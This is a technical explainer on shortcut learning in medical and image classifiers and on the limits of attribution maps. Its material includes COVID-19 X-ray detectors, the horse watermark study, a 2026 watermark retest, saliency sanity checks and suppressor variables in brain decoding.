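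$$L_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\|F(G(X)) - X\|_1\right] + \mathbb{E}_Y\left[\|G(F(Y)) - Y\|_1\right]$$

This encourages the generators to keep the patient's anatomy and change only what distinguishes the two groups. Comparing an X-ray before and after translation then shows those differences.

When $G$ turned a negative film into a positive one, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect. The attribution maps could show that the lungs mattered, but not how they would have to change. The generators also added or removed side markers and annotations and altered the brightness of the borders. The maps had already highlighted these areas, and the translated films showed what differed there.

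A CycleGAN is trained on the two groups of films without using the detector, so it might change features that the detector ignores. The researchers therefore ran the detectors on the translated films. Measured against the original labels, the AUC dropped from 0.991 to 0.14 for the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the second. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the detectors usually ranked the former negatives above the former positives, so the translated films worked as counterfactual images. But the generators had changed lungs, markers and borders together, so this result could not show which change had altered the detectors' scores.

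### Swapping the markers

To separate the causes, DeGrave and colleagues ran an *intervention test*, which changes, swaps or removes one part of the input and compares the effect on the model's output with that of a control change. They edited the X-rays by hand, swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative image and leaving the lungs untouched.

Any edit can change a model's output, however, because it leaves unnatural edges and covers part of the original image. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the marker and recorded the effect of each. The $p$-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of random patches and $r$ is the number that had a larger effect than the marker in the expected direction. With 1,000 patches, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

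The researchers tested the shoulders in a similar way. The maps had highlighted the shoulders and collarbones on positive films but not on negative ones. They also noticed that shoulders sat at the upper border of positive films and slightly lower on negative films, and suspected that the model was responding to shoulders in the top corners. They moved the shoulders of a negative film into those corners and, as a control, moved random patches to the same places. The preprint gives the outputs as log odds, and the table also lists them as probabilities.

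| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film receives the positive film's marker | −13.86 to −0.01 | 1 in a million to 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive film receives the negative film's marker | 10.00 to 4.37 | over 99.99% to 99% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up, first negative film | −11.24 to −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 to 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
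| Shoulders moved up, second negative film | −8.75 to −3.33 | 1 in 6,300 to 3.5% | 6 of 1,000 |

Changing the marker alone moved the model from near certainty that the negative film was negative to about even odds. The positive film stayed strongly positive without its own marker, so the model must also have used something else in it, which could have been the lungs or another shortcut. Moving the shoulders greatly changed the log odds, but the model would still have called both films negative.

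The researchers also swapped the markers of two films on which the maps had not highlighted them. The log odds changed by less than 0.1 on either film, no more than expected from random patches. This is evidence that the maps reflected which markers affected the model's output, and did not simply highlight every marker because it stood out.

All this evidence comes from a few films. The small $p$-values show that the marker had an unusual effect compared with other patches of the same film, but even testing 10,000 patches of that film would not show that the effect holds on others. To learn how much of the AUC of 0.992 depended on markers, one would have to swap or erase them throughout the test set and measure the drop.

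### Shortcuts that survive external validation

DeGrave and colleagues argue that shortcuts may partly explain even the external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70. For example, if men are more likely than women to be positive cases at every hospital, a model that can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray can use it as a shortcut at a new hospital too.

Such a shortcut has to be recognisable in the new data. To show that some are, the researchers trained models to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which passes from front to back in an anteroposterior (AP) film and from back to front in a posteroanterior (PA) film. Every AUC was 0.949 or higher, whether the test films came from the same dataset as the training films or from the other one.

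But a shortcut raises the external score only if it is also associated with the same diagnosis in both datasets. The preprint describes its patients in enough detail to check this.

| | NIH (negative) | GitHub-COVID (mostly positive) | Spain, negative | Spain, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| AP films | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

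Men are more common in the positive source in both datasets, but the difference is less than 8 percentage points, so a model that used only sex would have an AUC of about 0.54. Beam direction is a much better shortcut in the Spanish data, where it would give an AUC of about 0.77 by itself. But in the first dataset AP films are more common among the negatives, so the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.43, which is worse than chance. A model that relied on beam direction would therefore score lower in external validation. The association between age and the label also reverses between the datasets.

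Shoulder position may be a better candidate. The researchers averaged all the films from each source and concluded that the difference in position carries over from one dataset to the other. They did not estimate how much this difference adds to the external AUC. Their conclusion that only a minority of the models' performance reflects real signs of COVID-19 therefore goes further than their numbers support, although the warning about external validation is sound.

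Zech and colleagues had given a more general reason for the same warning. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. If these patients are more likely to have pneumonia at most hospitals, a model that recognises portable films could do well there while giving doctors little information they didn't have when they ordered the X-ray.

Using a model only where its developers trained it does not protect against this either. At Mount Sinai, a model distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 films, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency films with light and dark inverted. The researchers discovered this only when they looked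 through the images by hand.

### Keeping only the lungs

An obvious way to remove shortcuts in the corners and at the edges of a film is to remove everything outside the lungs. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) trained a network to outline the lungs on each film, then blanked out everything else and cropped the image. They trained models to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs on 2,678 films from eight sources, once with whole films and once with lungs only. They measured success by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and most of the cases it reports are true.

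The best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 for models trained on whole films to 0.83 for models trained on the lungs only. Teixeira and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. Their attribution maps support this, because the models trained on whole films often highlighted the upper corners, where hospitals print annotations, while those trained on the lungs mainly highlighted the lungs. They combined the maps of all test films to avoid choosing convenient examples.

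The researchers also trained models to identify the source of an X-ray instead of the disease. The F1 score was 0.93 with whole X-rays and 0.78 with only the lungs, so cropping had removed some of what distinguished the sources. But one collection, RSNA, remained easy to recognise from the lungs alone, with a score of 0.91. Because RSNA supplied most of the normal X-rays, a model could still use the source as a shortcut for classifying an X-ray as normal.

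This result shows that checking where a model's heat maps are bright can miss its use of information about a film's source. An expert looking for bright lungs and dark corners would have approved the models trained on cropped films, even though the pixels inside the lungs still carried that information. Zech and colleagues had found something similar when they divided NIH films into 49 regions. On average, their model could identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty from each of 36 regions alone.

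An X-ray's source can affect image quality across the whole film, and cropping to the lungs does not remove these differences. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models, called detectives, that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate positive from negative films, the dataset contains that shortcut. Tests with these detectives showed differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative films of COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

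Teixeira and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on lungs from one COVID-19 collection could recognise the disease in others. The best AUC was 0.9, well above the external scores in DeGrave's study. However, RSNA supplied negative films for both training and testing, so the models may have recognised these films by their source. Some researchers have masked the lungs and kept the rest of the image, which directly tests whether a model needs the lungs to detect the disease.

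Better data collection addresses the problem earlier. DeGrave and Janizek advise in Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative films. A hospital's markers and scanners would then no longer identify the disease, unless the hospital used different ones for sicker patients. The preprint also suggests training models to grade the visible signs of disease, because a yes-or-no label from a laboratory test may not correspond to anything on the film. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* proposes automated checks of a dataset before training and warns that adding data doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts.

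Models trained on data from one institution have produced much weaker results than the early detectors. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report an AUC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 model developed on 9,860 patients from a single institution. On a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, collected over a longer period, the AUC was 0.67.

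## Watermarks: whether attribution maps show what a model learned

The COVID-19 researchers used attribution maps to choose which parts of an X-ray to swap. This makes sense only if a bright area on a map has something to do with what the model learned. Well-known evidence that it does comes from a study of horse photographs, in which a map revealed that a model relied on a watermark. In 2026, another group added its own watermarks and found that the maps highlighted them almost regardless of what the model had learned.

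### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two models that recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs that researchers had long used to compare models. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers and gives each number a weight. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 82 percent for the network and 80 percent for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision is highest when a model ranks every picture containing a horse above every picture without one.

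The two models' heat maps were very different. On one picture, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text named the source of the photograph. The researchers then found similar text, which apparently nobody had noticed before, on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

Researchers edited some pictures to check whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the text. When they removed the text, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the text made almost no difference to the neural network.

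The maps came from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which divides a model's output among the pixels. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. LRP starts from the output and works backwards one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's share of the output (its relevance) among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

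$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $a_i$ is the value that neuron $i$ sends to it, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that connection. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

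When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator becomes tiny and the scores become huge. The LRP-ε variant prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator, and the LRP-αβ variant treats positive and negative contributions separately. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers spread the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels, which made the maps coarser.

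### Grouping the maps of a whole dataset

Looking at every map takes too long for a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups. It computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks each map to a small grid (20 by 20 in this study) and links it to the few maps most similar to it. In its basic form, it then computes the matrix

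$$L = D - W$$

where $W_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they do not, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each map. The eigenvalues of $L$, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, reveal the groups. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, so SpRAy looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. A person then inspects a few maps from each group.

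SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding event, and two highlighted the source text, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded non-square ones by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue border, which the network had learned to use to recognise them. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. When they padded the images differently, the network's output changed substantially.

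These results were a good reason to consider using explanation methods in validation. An attribution map revealed a shortcut that a held-out test could not, and SpRAy found another that nobody had suspected. But it took editing the images to prove that the models relied on these cues. The study also did not show how often LRP highlights a conspicuous object that a model has not learned to use.

### A retest with planted watermarks

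Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) addressed that gap in *Feature salience*. The group includes Stefan Haufe, who had already argued that explanation methods lack a clear definition of what they should show. The researchers took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset, one without watermarks and two with a pale, translucent logo and some text near the top of some pictures. In the confounded version, the watermark was on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal.

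They trained small neural networks on each version and tested each network on held-out pictures from every version. The table gives the average AUC over five random splits of the data and five networks per split.

| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
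| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded models had learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on the confounded data to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. They must also have used the animals, because a model that used only the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80 on the confounded data. The balanced models had seen just as many watermarks in training, but their AUC was the same on both kinds of data.

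If attribution maps show what a model has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more for the confounded models than for the others. Clark and colleagues tested this with five methods, including LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. Another was *integrated gradients*, a simpler form of the expected gradients in the COVID-19 study. It uses one fixed reference image $\bar{x}$, often a black one, instead of averaging over many:

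$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The remaining methods were Gradient SHAP, which estimates a similar quantity from random samples, and deconvolution, which sends a signal backwards through the network, dropping negative values.

For each map, the researchers ignored the signs of the scores and calculated the *relative importance of the watermark* (RIW):

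$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average score of the pixels in the watermarked area}}{\text{average score of all pixels in the picture}}$$

An RIW of 2 means that a pixel in the watermarked area received twice as much importance as the average pixel. The researchers computed the RIW for every test picture with and without the watermark. They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that a given factor explains.

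The table shows the average RIW for cat pictures with the watermark. The values for dogs were mostly a little lower. The last two columns show how much of the variation depended on whether the picture had a watermark and how much on whether the model was trained on the confounded or the balanced data.

| Method | Confounded models | Balanced models | Models trained without watermarks | $R^2$, watermark in the picture | $R^2$, confounded or balanced training |
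|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Without a watermark in the picture, the RIW was between about 1.0 and 1.2. Adding the watermark raised it for every model and method. The confounded models scored slightly higher than the balanced ones, and with so many pictures the difference was statistically significant, but it explained at most 3 percent of the variation. The highest scores came from models that had never seen a watermark in training, so someone who took a watermark that was bright in the attribution map as a sign of a shortcut would have rejected these models first.

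A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it as a shortcut, because the maps would look much the same for a model that does not. The fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 is strong evidence because the balanced models provide a control. Without a control, a fall can also mislead: the models trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded data, although they could not have learned the shortcut. The unfamiliar object in the images probably lowered their performance.

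### Edges and brightness

To find out what the maps reflected, Clark and colleagues compared them with an edge filter, which calculates how much each pixel differs from its four neighbours. The filter uses no information about the model or about cats and dogs. Its output looked similar to the attribution maps, and its RIW for watermarked cats was 1.79, close to most of the scores for the balanced models.

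The watermark was also brighter than its surroundings, so the researchers repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, using 0 for the brightest and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the models performed almost exactly as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and so did integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced models. LRP-αβ and deconvolution still highlighted the watermark. The formulas suggest a reason for the low scores. With a reference image of zeros, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value, and LRP's $z_{ij}$ contains the same kind of factor, so a pixel with a value near zero tends to get a low score. This cannot be the full explanation, since LRP-αβ also uses $z_{ij}$.

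Another experiment used a cue without edges. The researchers separated each of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles into hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The AUC of models trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when darkening and brightening no longer depended on the label.

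For these models, a dark picture was as informative about the label as a bright one, so maps that reflected this information should have given lightness extra importance in both. Instead, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of the model's training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both, and only for the confounded models, which is what a user would want.

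### Limits of the retest and evidence for the maps

Clark and colleagues ran the retest on everyday photographs, using one small type of network with three convolutional layers. They left the explanation methods at their default settings because developers recommend those settings and because tuning a method usually requires knowing the right answer in advance. Larger networks or X-rays could give different results. The retest also differs from the original case, in which a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network, relied on the source text.

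Another limit is that Clark and colleagues did not measure how much the output for each picture changed when they removed the watermark. If the watermark acted as a suppressor variable or was unfamiliar to the model, a map highlighting it would correctly show that it affected the output, but would still mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

Some results from 2019 also support the maps. The neural network's map did not highlight the source text on the horse picture, and removing the text barely affected that network. SpRAy found several groups in the Fisher vector classifier's maps, but only one main group in the network's maps of the same pictures and in the pictures themselves. If the maps had only reflected conspicuous objects, the text should have produced a group in all three. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two models, which confounds the comparison.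 The COVID-19 study likewise found two side markers that its maps did not highlight and that had almost no effect on the output.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a more controlled example, in which each picture contains a digit and a shape. One model was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of an untrained model. Maps may therefore distinguish between two objects that stand out about equally, but fail when a sharp-edged watermark competes with a cat. The second case is more worrying for medicine, because many signs of disease on a chest X-ray are faint, while the letters on the film are sharp and bright.

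### Replacing what the model learned with random numbers

Several years before the retest, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two simpler checks. One replaces the network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. The researchers randomized one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until no learned weights remained.

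The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, both changed and so passed the check. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its map stayed almost the same throughout. Its combination with Grad-CAM also failed. The maps from these two methods looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, and the edges in a photograph usually belong to the object.

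After the researchers randomized several groups of layers, the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline. But the signs of the scores became scrambled, and the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues explain that integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

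This helps explain the 2026 result, since Clark and colleagues removed the signs before calculating the RIW. Maps with signs might have separated their confounded and balanced models better. But a person looking at a heat map mainly notices where it is bright, and the bird example shows that the location of the bright areas can depend very little on the model.

In the other check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If someone trained a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses. On handwritten digits, the integrated gradients of a network trained on random labels still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might have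 accepted them as explanations.

Later studies disagree about which methods fail. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified responds to randomized weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the outcome depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task involves pictures with several objects. A method that passes on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

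Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between a new image model's maps before and after randomization, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a low correlation shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still highlight the wrong region.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the cat and dog experiment, the researchers could measure reliance on the watermark because they had put it there. Developers cannot do this for a shortcut they do not suspect, which is where explanations would be most useful. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in such cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis on knee X-rays and does not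 know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees as well as pictures of dogs, and planted a cue in one class of each training set. In the hand X-rays, for example, where the model had to estimate the age of the bones, they put the letters "MGH" on all films of children before puberty. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they calculated a score:

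$$SC = P\left[\text{model predicts class } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{model predicts another class without it}\right]$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If a model classifies 100 films as adult and reclassifies 90 of them as pre-puberty when the tag appears, its score is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 for any cue, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

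They then compared the explanations of faulty and normal models. When they already knew the cue and gave a faulty model images containing it, attribution maps could reveal visible cues such as the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blurred background. The maps could also falsely suggest that a normal model depended on a cue. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with their watermarks.

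An engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at films without it. The researchers simulated this by comparing the maps of faulty and normal models on such films. If the maps look alike, the engineer cannot tell from them that the model is faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the fault in this situation, including two that do not produce maps. One of these measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined with examples, and the other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Even if the maps had differed measurably, an engineer would usually have no normal model to compare with the faulty one.

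The researchers also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use. Only some of them knew which cues to look for. No explanation helped participants detect the faulty models unless they had that knowledge, and even then only the concept method helped, and only for visible cues. The clinicians who saw the age-biased pneumonia model had a similar problem, since nobody had told them to look for signs of age.

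*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to score how well any kind of explanation detects unsuspected shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test methods that group maps, such as SpRAy, which had found the blue borders without anyone suspecting them. Some of the researchers behind SpRAy have since tried to improve on it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) splits each map into several, one for each pattern that the network responds to. The researchers tested this on a widely used network that relies on watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons. One of the four extracted patterns captured the watermark, and its score separated the affected images from the others with an AUC of 0.91,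 compared with 0.84 for the best group from SpRAy.

This AUC is not enough to establish that the network relied on the watermark, because an edge filter might also separate marked from unmarked images. Better evidence comes from the next test, in which Chormai and colleagues pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the images that did not show cartons. This lowered the network's accuracy from about 82 to 76 percent, and subtracting the watermark pattern's contribution from the output recovered 3.6 percentage points. The method had therefore isolated something that affected the predictions. But the researchers chose a shortcut that was already known, so they could easily recognise which of the four patterns was the faulty one.

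## Brain decoding: why large weights can fall on uninformative signals

Neuroscientists had met misleading importance scores years before the watermark retest, in models simple enough to work through by hand.

*Brain decoding* uses a recording of a person's brain to predict what they are seeing or doing, or whether they have a disease. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen in thousands of voxels. Each electrode or voxel is a channel. Many decoders are linear. Like logistic regression, they compute a weighted sum of the readings and choose between two answers based on whether the sum is positive or negative.

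Because every channel has its own weight, researchers can colour a picture of the brain by weight, and they have often read such pictures as maps of where the brain carries out a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this reading can be badly wrong. The mistake is harmless in a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, since the device only has to decode accurately, but a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

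A simple example has two channels. The first picks up the brain signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only that disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves the brain signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equally large even though the second channel contains no information about the brain signal.

### The two-channel example with numbers

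In real recordings, the disturbance is rarely identical in two channels. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a version in which it is only similar. Suppose a decoder has to tell whether a person is imagining a movement of the left hand ($z = -1$) or the right hand ($z = +1$), and both are equally common. The two channels record

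$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with an average of zero. The noise has a variance of 0.8 in channel 1 and 0.5 in channel 2, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Channel 2 is independent of $z$, so a decoder with only this channel would be right half the time.

A decoder that uses only channel 1 would predict "right hand" whenever $x_1$ is positive. It would be wrong when noise pushes the reading across zero, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{0.8})$, or about 87 percent, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

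Channel 2 can improve on this because it reveals part of the noise in channel 1. The covariance of the two noises is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.506$. Dividing this by the variance of channel 2 gives 1.012, so the best estimate of the noise in channel 1 is 1.012 times the reading in channel 2. The decoder subtracts this estimate:

$$x_1 - 1.012\,x_2$$

The variance of the remaining noise is $0.8 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.288$, and the accuracy rises to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{0.288})$, or about 97 percent. No other rule is more accurate on these data. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.70 for channel 1 and −0.71 for channel 2.

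Suppose the person imagines moving the right hand and the readings are −0.3 in channel 1 and −1.2 in channel 2. Channel 1 alone gives the wrong answer. The negative reading in channel 2 suggests that noise has pulled channel 1 down by about 1.21. Adding this back gives 0.91, which has the correct positive sign.

Channel 2 is a *suppressor variable*, since it carries no information about the label by itself but helps the decoder remove noise from channel 1. Unlike a confounder, the source of the noise influences channel 1 but not the label.

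A suppressor's weight can be the largest, so ignoring small weights does not solve the problem. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the informative channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other channel 0.04, but the best decoder gave the second channel twice the weight of the first. This raised the correlation between output and label to 0.92. A point in time can also be a suppressor. A decoder that detects the brain's response to a picture may subtract the activity from just before the picture appeared, and a reader of its weights could then wrongly conclude that the brain responded in advance.

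### Turning weights into an activation pattern

The weights describe how to extract the signal from the channels. To find out where the signal is, one needs the reverse, a description of how strongly it appears in each channel. Haufe and colleagues call this the *activation pattern* and proved that it follows from the weights. For a decoder with one output $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\text{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

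where $w$ is the list of weights and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the recorded data. The product $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. Dividing by the output's variance changes only the scale.

In the two-channel example, the variance of channel 1 is 1.8, since the signal adds 1 to the noise variance of 0.8. The product is therefore

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 0.506 \\ 0.506 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.703 \\ -0.711 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.905 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

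Channel 2 gets zero. The decoder had subtracted everything in channel 1 that varied with channel 2, so its output no longer varies with channel 2 at all. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for this example uses the covariance of the noise alone. It gives channel 1 a smaller value, 0.20, but channel 2 still gets zero.)

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained three versions of logistic regression on each of 100 datasets. All three gave large weights to the upper right corner, which contained no signal. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 for plain logistic regression, and 0.65 and 0.76 for the two versions that penalise large weights. The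 correlation between the activation patterns and the true pattern was between 0.96 and 0.99. One of the penalties sets many weights to zero, which makes a map look cleaner, but a decoder may rely so heavily on the suppressor that its weight stays nonzero.

Real recordings have no known pattern to compare with, so the researchers used the physics of EEG as a check. They separated a resting person's recording into components with a strong alpha rhythm, a regular oscillation of about ten cycles a second, and tested how well a single electrical source in the brain could explain each component's activation pattern and weights. The activation patterns of five components fitted such a source with correlations of at least 0.96, while the correlations for the weights were between 0.27 and 0.56. The weights were always largest over the centre of the head, even for components that came from the visual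 areas at the back.

The proof behind the conversion covers only linear models, and the resulting pattern cannot separate two brain processes that tend to occur together. If the decoder extracts the signal poorly, leftover noise in its output also makes noisy channels appear in the pattern, so Haufe and colleagues advise checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, questioned how often weights mislead in practice. They took five minutes of resting activity from 38 electrodes implanted in a patient with epilepsy, divided it into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to one of them. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that received it. Both kinds of linear decoder they tested gave high weights to some electrodes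 without the signal, but only when the signal was weak, and these electrodes seldom ranked among the top ten. The standard method of testing each electrode separately also produced false positives.

This is good evidence that weight maps are sometimes meaningful. But in the two-channel example, the ratio of the weights depends only on the noise, so a stronger signal would not change it. The decoders in this study limited the size of their weights, which may be why they did not cancel out the noise once the conditions were easy to tell apart. The most reassuring results also came from signals spread over many electrodes, which leaves few electrodes that could be false positives. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda note that in real recordings of this kind, typically only 2 to 20 percent of channels respond to a particular condition. They add that researchers cannot easily tell which of the simulated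 situations their own data resemble.

### The same problem in other explanation methods

Decoders are an unusually simple case, and one might hope that methods designed to explain complex models avoid the problem. To test this, Wilming and Haufe's group needed a criterion that did not depend on any particular method. They proposed the *statistical association property*: a method has it if every feature that it marks as important is statistically associated with the label. In symbols,

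$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

where $e_j$ is the score of feature $X_j$, $Y$ is the label, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". A method that gives a suppressor a score other than zero does not have the property.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the results of popular methods in the two-channel example. The table shows the results of the main methods for the reading discussed above, −0.3 in channel 1 and −1.2 in channel 2. Permutation importance and the activation pattern describe the decoder as a whole, so their values are the same for every reading.

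| Method | Channel 1 (informative) | Channel 2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance, as loss of accuracy | 47 points | 16 points |
| Shapley value, link between channels cut | −0.21 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value, link between channels kept | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual, change needed to reach the decision boundary | −0.45 | +0.46 |
| Activation pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

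The gradient of a linear model is its weights. For such a model, the widely used method *LIME* approximately recovers the same weights, up to a common scale, including the one for the suppressor. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the original. It then uses the small model's weights as the explanation.

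Permutation importance shuffles one channel's readings across the test cases and measures how much worse the model performs. After shuffling, the value the decoder subtracts for channel 2 is no longer related to the noise in channel 1. Accuracy falls from 97 to 81 percent, which is worse than using channel 1 alone.

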